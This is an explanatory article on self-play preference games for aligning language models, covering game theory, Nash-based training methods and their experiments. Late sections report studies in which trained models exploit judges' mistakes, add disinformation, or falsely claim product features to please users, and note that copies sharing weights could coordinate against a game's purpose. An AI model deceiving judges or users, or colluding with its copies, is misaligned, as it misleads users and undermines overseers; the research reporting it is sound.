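# Self-play alignment games in which the players cannot observe each other

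## What a player can see, and why it changes the game

Self-play is a way of training an AI system by having it play a game against a current or earlier copy of itself. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned this way in 1959, and self-play was part of the training of DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat top human players at Go in 2016. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people want, have since used the method for tasks where, unlike in Go, no rule determines the winner, such as deciding which of two answers to a medical question is more honest. An alignment game therefore needs a judge, either a person or a model trained to stand in for one, to look at what the players produced and pick a winner.

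Suppose two copies of a language model get the same question. They might write their answers without seeing each other's, after which a judge picks one. Or they might argue, each reading what the other has said before it replies. This second arrangement is the idea behind debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The model, the question, the judge and the reward for winning can be the same in both arrangements. But training will push the model toward different behaviour in each, because a player who has read its rival's answer can attack the mistakes in it, while a player who hasn't must prepare for anything the rival might have written.

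In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, the information structure of a game is the set of rules that fix what each player has seen when it must move. A language model has "seen" something if it is in the model's input. A trajectory is everything one player does in one run of the game, such as a full response or a whole conversation, and play is blind when neither player sees any of the other's moves before finishing its own. Many alignment games are also zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. If the two payoffs add up to a fixed number other than zero, as when a judge divides one point between the players, the game is called constant-sum. This difference doesn't change how anyone should play.

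### Rock-paper-scissors under three sets of rules

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to solve completely. Let a win pay 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, neither player sees the other's move before choosing their own. A pure strategy always plays the same move, such as rock, while a mixed strategy picks moves at random with fixed probabilities. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) compares the two by their worst cases. A pure strategy can lose every round, for a payoff of −1, because an opponent may always play the move that beats it. Playing each move with probability one third has a worst-case average payoff of 0.

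No other mixture does as well as choosing each move a third of the time. If a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, an opponent earns *s* − *p* on average by playing rock, *r* − *s* by playing paper and *p* − *r* by playing scissors. These add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive and the opponent has a move that wins on average. They are all zero only when *r*, *p* and *s* are equal. A player who chooses scissors 60% of the time and the other moves 20% each loses an average of 0.4 a round to an opponent who always plays rock. The uniform player breaks even on average against every opponent, which amounts to winning half the time if a tie counts as half a win.

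When both players choose each of their actions with equal probability, they are in a Nash equilibrium, which means neither can gain by changing only its own strategy.

If the second player sees the first player's move before choosing, it can answer rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock, and win every round. Randomising no longer protects the first player, because the second player sees the resulting move.

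Suppose instead that the first player must publish its probabilities but draws its move in secret. *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (2021) contains a formal version of these rules, in which a leader reveals its policy to a follower and then both act at once. A player who publishes "always rock" would lose to paper every time. But publishing one third each "does not hurt one bit", as Conitzer (2016) puts it in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, because even an opponent who knows the probabilities has no reply that earns more than zero on average.

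This holds well beyond rock-paper-scissors. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite two-player zero-sum game

max over *x* of min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = min over *y* of max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*),

where *x* and *y* are the players' mixed strategies and *u* is the first player's average payoff. On the left, the first player reveals its probabilities and the second replies to them. On the right, the second player reveals and the first replies. Since the two sides are equal, a player who has found its best probabilities loses nothing by showing them. Conitzer notes one exception, which is an opponent who plays badly. Against somebody who always plays scissors, a commitment to the uniform mixture throws away an easy win.

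### When an observer helps the player under observation

Having your move seen is bad in rock-paper-scissors because the players want exactly opposite things. When players' interests overlap, a player can do better by letting the other player see their move.

Games of this kind have their own solution concept. In a Stackelberg equilibrium a leader commits first, a follower answers after seeing the commitment, and the leader chooses with that answer in mind. The leader may commit to a particular move or, as with the published odds, to a set of probabilities. Conitzer uses a small game in which player 1 chooses Up or Down and player 2 chooses Left or Right. Each cell gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's:

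| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Player 1's payoff from the same table depends on what player 2 can see. If both choose blind, player 1 plays Up, which gives it a higher payoff than Down in either column. Player 2 can work this out and plays Left, so each gets 1. If player 1 can commit to Down where player 2 can see it, player 2 prefers Right, and player 1 gets 2. If player 1 can instead visibly commit to probabilities, it can play Down slightly more than half the time. Right is still player 2's better reply, and player 1 sometimes gets 3, so its average payoff approaches 2.5.

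Up is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best for the player whatever the others do. When every player has a dominant strategy and plays it, the result is a dominant-strategy equilibrium. The standard example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Turocy and von Stengel (2003) explain in *Game Theory* that no bid does better than the object's true worth to the bidder, so nobody needs to guess the other bids. A player with a dominant strategy doesn't need to see the other's move to choose its own, but it may still gain a good deal from having its own move seen, as player 1 does above.

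When players can see each other's moves, they also have to judge which threats to believe. Turocy and von Stengel describe a firm that offers high or low quality and a customer who sees the quality before deciding whether to buy. If the customer plans never to buy, the firm has no reason to pay for high quality. Low quality with no sale is then a Nash equilibrium, because neither side gains by changing its plan alone. But the customer's plan is not credible, because if the firm did offer high quality, the customer would be better off buying. A subgame perfect equilibrium rules out such plans by requiring every player to act optimally at every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches. In this game, that means high quality and a sale, with a payoff of 2 to each side. If the customer has to decide without seeing the quality, the firm offers low quality, the customer doesn't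 buy, and each gets 1.

### Why hidden moves call for chance

In a finite two-player zero-sum game such as chess, where the players move one at a time and see every earlier move, each player has an optimal strategy that involves no randomising. The proof works backwards from the end. At the last decision, the player to move picks the move that leads to the best outcome for them, and that outcome becomes the value of the position. The player making the decision before it can then choose among known values, and so on back to the opening. Randomising never helps, because an average of several values cannot be higher than the best of them. Textbooks often credit this result to Ernst Zermelo, who wrote about chess in 1913, but Schwalbe and Walker, in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, found that most modern statements of "Zermelo's theorem" only partly match what he did.

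When moves are hidden, the argument fails at its first step, because no last decision can be solved by itself. An information set is a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart, so the player has to act the same way in all of them. Rock-paper-scissors can be drawn as a game in which the first player moves and then covers its hand. The second player then has a single information set containing three positions, each with a different best move. Which move is best on average depends on how likely each position is, and that depends on the first player's strategy, which has not been worked out yet.

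Under this definition, players in the ordinary game don't have to move at the same time. Two answers written an hour apart still make a blind game, as long as the second writer has not read the first answer.

Hidden moves may require players to randomize, but they don't always. Conitzer's players don't need to, even when they choose without seeing each other's moves. If a judge ranks all possible answers consistently from best to worst, a model that can't see its opponent's answer should write the best one. If the judge instead prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the model needs to randomize, as in rock-paper-scissors. Schmid also links the number of moves a player may need to mix to how uncertain it is about its opponent's position. When the opponent can only be in one position, one move is enough.

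Hidden information makes training harder, because a training run may not reach the equilibrium that the game rewards. In the simplest form of self-play, each player in turn learns the best reply to the other's latest strategy. Schmid proves that if this process settles down, it has settled on a Nash equilibrium, but it may never settle. In rock-paper-scissors, if one player favours rock, its opponent learns to play paper, the first player then learns scissors, and the opponent learns rock, so the strategies keep cycling and never converge to the uniform mixture. Schmid warns that many popular reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO, a common choice for training language models, fail to find optimal play in games with hidden information.

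### Four things that "observing the other player" can mean

So far, a player has seen either a move or the probabilities used to choose it. Alignment games involve at least two more kinds of observation, and all of these are easy to confuse.

A player's *policy* is how likely it is to do each thing in each situation, and its *move* is the actual answer or argument it gives. If a rock-paper-scissors player chooses uniformly at random, an opponent who knows that policy can only break even on average, but one who sees each move before choosing can win every time.

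A player might also see the other's *private reasoning*. Two chess players look at the same board but can't see each other's thoughts. Irving and colleagues point out that because real players have limited computing power, even an open game like this is somewhat like a game with hidden information. To address this in debate, they suggested letting each model read the other's activations (the internal numbers a neural network computes) from earlier turns. They expected this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. Visible reasoning can also turn a player into a Stackelberg leader. The UK's AI Security Institute notes in its research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* that an AI able to share part of its code or its written reasoning could make commitments that others have reason to believe.

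Finally, a player may or may not see *what the other player was told*, which includes its instructions and any facts that only it received. Turocy and von Stengel give an example where this matters even though every move is visible. A startup has launched a new technology, and there is a 50% chance that a large company has a strong rival product in development. Only the large company knows whether it does. If it does, it announces a product; if not, it can give up the market or bluff by announcing one anyway. The startup sees the announcement and must either sell itself or stay in business. Selling earns it $4 million either way, while staying in business earns it $20 million if the company is bluffing and loses it $4 million if not.

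In equilibrium, a weak company bluffs half the time. An announcement therefore comes from a strong company two times in three, and staying in is worth (2/3)(−4) + (1/3)(20) = 4 to the startup, the same as selling. The startup stays in three quarters of the time, which leaves a weak company indifferent between bluffing and giving up. On average, the company makes 9 and the startup 7. If the startup could see the company's position, it would sell to a strong rival and stay in against a weak one. Bluffing would stop, and the averages would be 6 and 10. Although the startup sees every move the company makes, not knowing this one private fact costs it 3 million on average and forces both sides to randomise.

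These distinctions matter in self-play, where a model plays a copy of itself. Irving and colleagues propose using the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a network's behaviour, for both debaters, so that neither is stronger. Each debater may then know its opponent's policy very well, since it is also its own, without having seen anything the opponent has written in this game. This resembles the game with published odds. If the model always produces the same output for the same input, and both copies get the same input, knowing the policy amounts to knowing the move. If the copies sample their words at random, or work from different instructions, knowing the policy is not enough to know exactly what the opponent has written.

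By the minimax theorem, this kind of self-knowledge is harmless in a zero-sum game at equilibrium. Short of equilibrium, it lets an opponent exploit every bad habit, as when someone plays rock against a player who favors scissors, and that may well be useful in training. It is more worrying outside zero-sum games, because shared weights could let two copies coordinate against the purpose of the game without exchanging a message. AISI lists it as an open problem to define exactly what "independent" should mean when a safety scheme relies on independent models to check each other.

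Nine kinds of alignment game divide up what the players can see as follows.

| Game | Who sees what |
|---|---|
| Two answers compared | Neither player sees the other's answer before finishing its own |
| Two conversations compared | Each player sees its own conversation and nothing of the other's |
| Answer and response | The second player reads the first player's answer before writing |
| Debate | Each player reads the other's earlier arguments |
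| Debate with rules on commitment | The rules fix what a player must commit to before it reads the other's reply |
| Separated provers | The questioner sees all the answers; neither prover sees the other's |
| Hidden test | The model writes its solutions without seeing the test |
| Open messages, private thoughts | Each player reads the other's messages, but not its reasoning or instructions |
| Reward for agreement | Neither player sees the other's answer before giving its own |

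## Two answers written separately and compared

The game in the top row of this table is close to how developers already train chatbots. Somebody reads a prompt and two answers, and picks the better one. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. They then train the language model to write high-scoring answers. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proposed dropping the score and treating the comparison as a game.

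Two players get the same prompt *x*. One writes an answer *y*, the other writes *y′*, and neither sees the other's text. A preference model then acts as judge. It takes both answers and gives P(*y* ≻ *y′* | *x*), the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer *y*. If the players' policies are π and π′, the payoff to the first player is

P(π ≻ π′) is the average of P(*y* ≻ *y′* | *x*), with *y* drawn from π(· | *x*) and *y′* drawn from π′(· | *x*).

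The other player gets 1 minus this, so the game is constant-sum. The aim of training is to find

π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

which is the policy with the best worst case. Because the players could swap seats without changing anything, the best worst case is a win rate of one half, and π* wins at least half the time against any rival. In social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, this policy is the minimax winner, or von Neumann winner.

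A preference model is most accurate on text like the text it learned from, so a policy that strays too far may end up winning with strange answers that the judge misreads. To discourage this, Munos and colleagues add a penalty:

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ).

Here μ is a reference model, typically the language model before this training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a policy's probabilities are from the reference model's, and τ sets how strongly the game penalizes that distance. Each player gains what its rival loses to the penalty, so the game stays constant-sum. With the penalty, the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

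### A cycle that no score can represent

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) note in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when some reward function explains all the preferences, the minimax winner is the best policy for that reward. Finding the minimax winner and maximizing a reward produce different policies when preferences form a cycle, which can happen even if every annotator is consistent.

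Suppose 40% of annotators rank three answers A over B over C, 35% rank them B over C over A, and 25% rank them C over A over B. The first and third groups put A above B, so A beats B 65% of the time. The first and second groups put B above C, so B beats C 75% of the time. The second and third groups put C above A, so C beats A 60% of the time.

| Chance of winning | against A | against B | against C |
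|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 65% | 40% |
| B | 35% | 50% | 75% |
| C | 60% | 25% | 50% |

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, P(*y* ≻ *y′*) = σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*)). The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns the difference between the scores *r*(*y*) and *r*(*y′*) into a probability, which is above one half only if *y* has the higher score. No scores can match the table, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A.

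Developers can still fit the scores, but the result will be a compromise. If the data contain each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores rank the answers by their total wins. B comes first with 35 + 75 = 110, ahead of A with 105 and C with 85. The fitted scores give B about a 52% chance of beating A, but the real figure is 35%. A model trained to maximise this score would always write B, and would lose to A nearly two times in three.

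The compromise also depends on which answers the annotators compared. If they had compared A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, A would rank first instead. Munos and colleagues see this as a general weakness of reward models. The chance that a person prefers *y* to *y′* doesn't depend on where the two answers came from, so a preference model with enough data should not have this problem.

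To find the equilibrium, let a player write A, B and C with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*. A rival's chance of winning then differs from one half by

- 0.15*b* − 0.10*c* if it writes A,
- 0.25*c* − 0.15*a* if it writes B,
- 0.10*a* − 0.25*b* if it writes C.

At equilibrium none of these can be positive. If we multiply them by *a*, *b* and *c* and add them up, everything cancels, so when all three answers are in use each expression must be exactly zero. (Leaving an answer out always gives the rival some reply that wins on average.) This means that *c* = 1.5*b* and *a* = 2.5*b*. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the player writes A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Against this mixture

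- A wins 0.5 × 50 + 0.2 × 65 + 0.3 × 40 = 25 + 13 + 12 = 50% of the time,
- B wins 0.5 × 35 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.3 × 75 = 17.5 + 10 + 22.5 = 50%,
- C wins 0.5 × 60 + 0.2 × 25 + 0.3 × 50 = 30 + 5 + 15 = 50%.

A rival that must write its answer without seeing the equilibrium policy's answer cannot win more than half of comparisons on average. The equilibrium policy gives B least often, even though the reward model scores B highest.

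Munos and colleagues give a similar example in which three types of annotator are almost equally common. When one type's share rises from slightly under a third to slightly over it, a model trained on a reward score switches from always writing one answer to always writing another, while the equilibrium mixture barely changes. They argue that the mixture represents a divided population better, which seems right when people disagree about style or tone.

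### Training one player instead of two

The obvious way to find the equilibrium is to train two models against each other, but this kind of training is often unstable, and two large models take up a lot of memory. Swamy and colleagues showed that one model is enough. Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), repeats four steps:

1. Sample several trajectories from the current policy.
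2. Have the preference model compare each trajectory with the others.
3. Give each trajectory a reward equal to its win rate.
4. Use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to make trajectories with high win rates more likely.

Suppose the current model writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. In a large sample, A's win rate is 50.5%, B's is 40.5% and C's is 55.5%, so the update makes C more likely. An answer's reward depends on what the model currently tends to write, so it changes as the model does.

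One model can serve as both players because the game is antisymmetric. Setting *u* = 2P − 1 puts preferences on a scale from −1 to 1, and then *u*(*y*, *y′*) = −*u*(*y′*, *y*), since whatever one answer gains the other loses. Suppose two players start with the same policy and use the same learning algorithm. The first player's reward for writing *y* is *u*(*y*, *q*), where *q* is the second player's policy. The second player's reward for writing *y* is −*u*(*p*, *y*), where *p* is the first player's policy, and by antisymmetry this equals *u*(*y*, *p*). Since *p* and *q* are the same, both players face the same rewards and make the same update. Their policies therefore stay identical in every round, so only one player needs to be trained.

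SPO's guarantee depends on a player's regret after *T* rounds, Reg(*T*), which is how much more the player would have earned by using the best single policy throughout. A no-regret algorithm has regret per round, Reg(*T*)/*T*, that shrinks to zero as *T* grows. Many standard methods, including gradient descent, have this property. Swamy and colleagues prove that if SPO uses such an algorithm and produces policies *p*₁, …, *p*_T, the average policy (*p*₁ + … + *p*_T)/*T* is a minimax winner to within 2Reg(*T*)/*T*.

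In every round the model plays against itself, so it scores *u*(*p*_t, *p*_t) = 0. Its regret is at most Reg(*T*), so any fixed rival would have scored at most Reg(*T*) in total against the policies *p*₁ to *p*_T. Dividing this total by *T* gives the rival's score against the average policy, so no rival can beat the average policy by more than Reg(*T*)/*T*. The theorem's factor of 2 comes from counting both players. With standard algorithms the gap shrinks like 1/√*T*, or roughly like 1/*T* if one policy beats all the others by a clear margin.

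### Why the latest policy may keep cycling

The theorem covers the average of all the policies, but developers usually want to release the latest one. With the preference table above, the latest policy can cycle as in rock-paper-scissors, from mostly A to mostly C, then to mostly B and back to mostly A. Over a long run, the model's answers can average 50% A, 20% B and 30% C even if no single version of the model is close to this mixture.

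Swamy and colleagues produced such a cycle with a simulated four-legged robot on a flat plane. They set up the preferences so that a run loses to any run that ends in the next 45-degree slice around the centre, and if two runs end in the same slice, the one that ends further out wins. No end point beats all the others. During training the robot's end point moved in full circles, so on average its behaviour looked the way the minimax winner's should.

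To use the average policy of a language model, a developer would have to store every version and pick one at random for each answer. In practice, developers release a single version. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented a related method, Direct Nash Optimization, and they acknowledge that none of their experiments tests the averaged policy the guarantee covers.

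Other methods make the latest policy converge. In Munos and colleagues' Nash-MD, the model competes against a blend of itself and the reference model. Each step removes a fraction of the remaining distance to the equilibrium, apart from a small error, and after *T* steps the distance (measured by KL) is at most 8/(τ²(*T* + 1)). The penalty acts a bit like friction on a swinging pendulum. But the policy converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty, and the guarantee gets weaker as the penalty's weight, τ, gets smaller.

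Nash-MD's blending works with only one type of penalty. In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) instead add a penalty directly to the training loss, so they can choose among several types. They prove that the latest policy still converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game if the penalty has the right shape and the steps are small enough.

*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does without the penalty by using an "optimistic" update. The model makes a provisional update, measures win rates against the resulting policy, then goes back and uses those win rates to make the real update. In effect, it trains against a prediction of its opponent's next policy. After an initial period, the latest policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game, and the number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of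 the required accuracy.

The proof assumes that every possible answer appears in some equilibrium. This is true of A, B and C above. But a language model can also write gibberish that loses to everything and appears in no equilibrium, so the assumption looks hard to satisfy for real text. Chen and colleagues tested the method on artificial games with 10 or 100 possible actions and didn't have the computing resources to try it on a large language model.

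### Experiments

Swamy and colleagues first tested SPO on small games and simulated robots. When the combined preferences of three groups of annotators formed a cycle over three options, SPO found the minimax winner almost exactly, while a reward model always pushed the policy toward a single option. On robot tasks with a true reward, which should favour a reward model, SPO generally learned at least as efficiently. When the researchers flipped preference labels at random, SPO did worse on some tasks, perhaps because it had no reward model to average out the noise.

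Munos and colleagues tested their approach on summarising text, with a large language model as the judge. A model trained only to beat the starting model did so 94% of the time but won just 21% of comparisons with a model trained by self-play, which illustrates why the objective considers every possible rival. The best Nash-MD model beat an RLHF model about 60% of the time, though Munos and colleagues warn against treating this as a fair contest because the two methods relied on different judges.

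Larger experiments with language models came with Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. Confusingly, their method has the same full name as SPO, and they shorten it to SPPO. They developed it independently, for language models rather than robots. The underlying update is

π_(t+1)(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_t(*y* | *x*) · exp(η P(*y* ≻ π_t | *x*)),

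where P(*y* ≻ π_t | *x*) is the answer's win rate against the current model and η is the step size. In practice they sample several answers to each prompt, estimate the win rates, and train the model to raise the probability of answers that win more than half the time and lower the rest. Again, the guarantee is for the average policy.

Wu and colleagues tested SPPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares a system's answers with those of a reference system, in this case GPT-4 Turbo. SPPO raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers, from about 17% to 28.5%. The judge used in training had only 0.4 billion parameters.

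When Tang and colleagues ran SPPO for more rounds, its score began to fall after the third. They suspect that the model had started to exploit the judge's mistakes. Adding a penalty helped on all three of the models they tried:

| Starting model | SPPO | RSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.5% | 35.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.8% | 43.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 50.5% | 51.8% |

The penalty also made Mistral-7B's answers to the same prompt more varied. *S-SPPO* (2026) traces another instability to judges that confidently prefer one of two answers that mean nearly the same thing. Correcting for this brought a Llama-3-8B model to 47.5%.

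In the study by Tsai and colleagues, published in November 2026 but based on runs from 2024, three rounds of Direct Nash Optimization raised Llama 3.1 8B from 31.7% to 45.3% against GPT-4o, and Mistral 7B from 6.8% to 18.4%. But GPT-4o also supplied model answers for training, rated the candidates and judged the final test, so some of the gain may reflect a bias in GPT-4o toward text like its own. Answers also got longer, from an average of 1,375 characters to 7,506 for Mistral.

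None of these language-model results shows that handling cycles caused the gains. Tsai and colleagues say they did not test this. In the comparison by Tang and colleagues, SimPO, which assumes that a single score exists, beat SPPO, reaching 32.1% with Mistral-7B. Training on fresh answers from the current model may well matter more than the game theory.

### Winning is not the same as being right

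Suppose A, B and C are three contradictory answers to a factual question, and B is true. With the annotators from the example, the equilibrium policy gives the true answer 20% of the time. That policy is still the minimax winner, because an answer's truth affects the payoff only by affecting the judge's preferences.

In a simpler case, one answer is honest and the other adds an appealing falsehood. The judge notices the falsehood with probability *d* and then picks the honest answer. If the judge misses it, the embellished answer wins with probability *w*. Overall, embellishing beats honesty with probability (1 − *d*)*w*. If this is above one half, embellishing is a dominant strategy, since it beats an honest rival more often than not and ties with an embellishing one. If it's below one half, honesty is dominant. With *w* = 0.8, honesty is dominant when the judge catches the falsehood more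 than 37.5% of the time.

The result therefore depends on how often the judge catches the falsehood. The honest player can do little to help, because it hasn't read the other answer and can't point out the mistake. It could warn the judge about errors its rival might make, but it would be guessing. Seeing the two answers side by side helps the judge somewhat, because a contradiction shows that at least one is wrong, but the judge still has to work out which.

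Judges can miss major flaws in answers. Tsai and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model got a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 by giving the same specially crafted text to every prompt.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how training on this kind of contest affects models' honesty. A model wrote two separate messages from the same product description, candidate's biography or news article. Twenty simulated readers each chose between the messages, and the model then trained on the one most preferred. El and Zou told the models to stay truthful. After training on social media posts and the readers' written reactions to them, Qwen3-8B won 57.5% of contests against its original version, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama-3.1-8B won about 56% of sales contests after the same kind of training, and misrepresentation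 in its pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%.

Harmful behaviour increased in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm. But most of the increases were small in absolute terms, and Llama's disinformation on social media fell. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in win rate, so more dishonesty didn't always lead to more wins. El and Zou trained each model for only one pass, so the game was nowhere near equilibrium.

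The effect can be much larger when the judge has no way to check a claim. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied shopping assistants trained for immediate user satisfaction. The assistants had no rival in training, so the study tests the effect of pleasing a judge rather than the effect of the game itself. When the assistant didn't know whether a product had the feature the user wanted, it claimed the feature was present 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% after. When it knew the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's beliefs, estimated from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, stayed largely intact, which suggests that it could still tell what was true but had become "uncommitted to reporting it".

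## Whole conversations held separately and compared

Many tasks take more than one turn. A tutor has to find out what a student already knows, and a travel assistant has to look up trains before it can propose a route. The comparison game extends to these tasks by having each player hold its own conversation with a user, or with a tool such as a search engine. A judge compares the two conversations, either at the end or after every turn.

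A blind player sees none of its rival's conversation, but it can still adapt to its own user. By the fifth turn, it has read four of that user's replies. It can't tell whether it is ahead of its rival or behind, though, and this can change how it should play.

### A two-turn game

Suppose that turn one leaves each conversation at quality 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the players do. In turn two, each player can keep its conversation's quality or gamble. Gambling changes the quality to 2 with probability 0.3 and to −1 otherwise. The conversation with the higher final quality wins, and a tie counts as half a win.

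A blind player at 1 should keep. Whatever the rival's plan, keeping wins at least 20 percentage points more often than gambling. That leaves the choice at 0. The player knows that its rival is equally likely to be at 0 or at 1, and that a rival at 1 will keep. If a rival at 0 gambles, the chances of winning are:

| Blind player at 0 | Rival at 0, gambling | Rival at 1, keeping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
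| Keep | 70% | 0% | 35% |
| Gamble | 50% | 30% | 40% |

Gambling is better by 5 points. If a rival at 0 kept instead, both figures in the first column would fall by 20 points and gambling would still be ahead by 5. So a blind player at 0 always gambles.

Suppose both players can see both qualities before turn two. If the qualities are equal, keeping is better, because a gamble fails 70% of the time. If one player is at 0 and the other at 1, the player at 0 gambles, since keeping would certainly lose, and the player at 1 keeps. A player that sees its rival's quality therefore keeps at 0–0, where a blind player would gamble. If only one player could see the rival's quality, it would win 55% of games against a blind player using the equilibrium strategy.

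### The formal game

Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, describe this kind of contest as a Markov game, which moves through a series of states, each depending only on the previous state and on what the players did there. A player's own state at turn *h* is its conversation so far,

*s*_h = [*x*₁, *a*₁, …, *x*_(h−1), *a*_(h−1), *x*_h],

where each *x* is a message from the user and each *a* is an answer from the model. The player writes *a*_h, and the user's next message comes from a distribution that depends on *s*_h and *a*_h. The rival has its own state *s′*_h and writes *a′*_h. Both conversations start from the same prompt, *x*₁.

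The state of the whole game is the pair (*s*_h, *s′*_h), but each policy takes in only its own half. This makes the game partially observable. At each of the *H* turns, the first player receives

*r*(*s*_h, *a*_h, *s′*_h, *a′*_h) = P([*s*_h, *a*_h] ≻ [*s′*_h, *a′*_h]),

the probability that the judge prefers its conversation up to that point, and the rival receives the rest. The payoffs add up to *H*, so the game is constant-sum, and the aim is again the policy with the best worst case. The same notation covers a mathematical proof or calculation if the later user messages are empty and each *a*_h is one step of reasoning.

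Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) had already described this structure in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* as two independent copies of one task, linked only by the payoff. They proved that if each player can use only its own trajectory, the equilibrium policies are von Neumann winners of the original task.

Standard methods for Markov games assume both players see a common state. An algorithm can then work out the best move for each pair of states separately. In the two-turn game, it would find that a player at 0 should keep if the rival is at 0 and gamble if the rival is at 1. A blind player can't follow this rule, because the two situations belong to one information set. It has to make the same choice in both, based on how often each occurs.

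### Working with occupancy measures

Wu, Viano and colleagues avoid this problem by optimising how often each situation occurs. An occupancy measure *d*_h(*s*, *a*) is the probability that a player is in conversation *s* at turn *h* and gives answer *a*. In the two-turn game, the blind equilibrium policy puts probability ½ on "at 0, gamble" and ½ on "at 1, keep".

For two players, the occupancy measure covers both conversations at once. Once the opening prompt is fixed, it splits into a product:

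*d*_h(*s*, *a*, *s′*, *a′* | *x*₁) = *d*_h(*s*, *a* | *x*₁) · *d′*_h(*s′*, *a′* | *x*₁).

For a fixed prompt, the conversations are independent because nothing that one player writes can reach the other player or the other player's user. The prompt has to be fixed because the conversations share it. If half of all prompts are about tax and half are about cooking, each conversation has a 50% chance of being about tax. The chance that both are about tax is also 50%, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent, because the players always get the same prompt.

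Multiplying the players' separate probabilities would give the wrong joint probability if the players could see each other. In the sighted version of the two-turn game, each player gambles from 0 in a quarter of games. If they acted independently, both would do so in one game in sixteen, but they never both do, because a player gambles only when its rival is ahead.

With the product, the expected payoff for a given prompt becomes

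Σ_h Σ *d*_h(*s*, *a* | *x*₁) · *r*(*s*, *a*, *s′*, *a′*) · *d′*_h(*s′*, *a′* | *x*₁),

where the inner sum runs over all conversations and answers of both players. The payoff in rock-paper-scissors has the same form: one player's probabilities, times a table of payoffs, times the other player's probabilities. A payoff written in terms of turn-by-turn policies is harder to optimise, because the chance of reaching a late turn multiplies together the probabilities of all the answers before it.

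Not every set of numbers is a possible occupancy measure. The probability of being in a conversation at one turn has to equal the probability of arriving there from the turn before. Within this constraint, an algorithm can optimise *d* directly and then recover a policy by dividing:

π(*a* | *s*) = *d*(*s*, *a*) / Σ_a *d*(*s*, *a*).

The result depends only on the player's own conversation, as blind play requires.

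Their algorithm, Optimistic Multi-step Preference Optimization (OMPO), updates the occupancy measure by

*d*^(t+1) = arg max over *d* of β⟨*d*, 2*r*^t − *r*^(t−1)⟩ − D(*d*, *d*^t).

Here *r*^t is the average payoff of each answer against the model's own behaviour in round *t*, the angle brackets weight these payoffs by *d*, D penalises large changes, and β sets the step size. The term 2*r*^t − *r*^(t−1) is a forecast and plays the same role as the provisional update in Chen and colleagues' method. If an answer's win rate rose from 50% to 55% in the last round, the update uses 60%.

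Suppose training stops once no rival can gain more than ε over the equilibrium payoff. A version without the forecast, called MPO, needs at most 16*H*⁴ log(1/π_min)/ε² updates, where π_min is the lowest probability the starting model gives to any answer. OMPO needs at most 10*H* log(1/*d*_min)/(βε), where *d*_min is the lowest value in the starting occupancy measure. Making ε ten times smaller raises MPO's bound a hundredfold and OMPO's tenfold. Earlier methods for this kind of game, including SPO, also had bounds of order 1/ε². On ten randomly generated gridworlds, small enough to compute every payoff exactly, OMPO came very close to equilibrium after about 100 updates, while MPO took about 2,000.

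Both guarantees are for an average over all rounds. In principle, a developer could average the occupancy measures and then divide to get a single policy to release. But nobody can list every possible conversation with a language model, so the practical versions of both algorithms return the latest policy.

### Judging every turn or only the end

Wu, Viano and colleagues have the judge compare the conversations at every turn. They point out that a user's later questions may have little to do with the earlier ones, in which case the later answers only add noise to the judgment of the first. In mathematics, a solution can reach the right answer despite a mistake, and a judge that looks only at the final answer may miss it.

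In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Lang and colleagues (2024) compare only finished conversations rather than individual replies. A chatbot that asks for more details may look worse than one that answers straight away, until the judge sees how the user responds and how much better the final answer is. A car dealer's high opening price may look like a mistake but turn out to be part of a good strategy.

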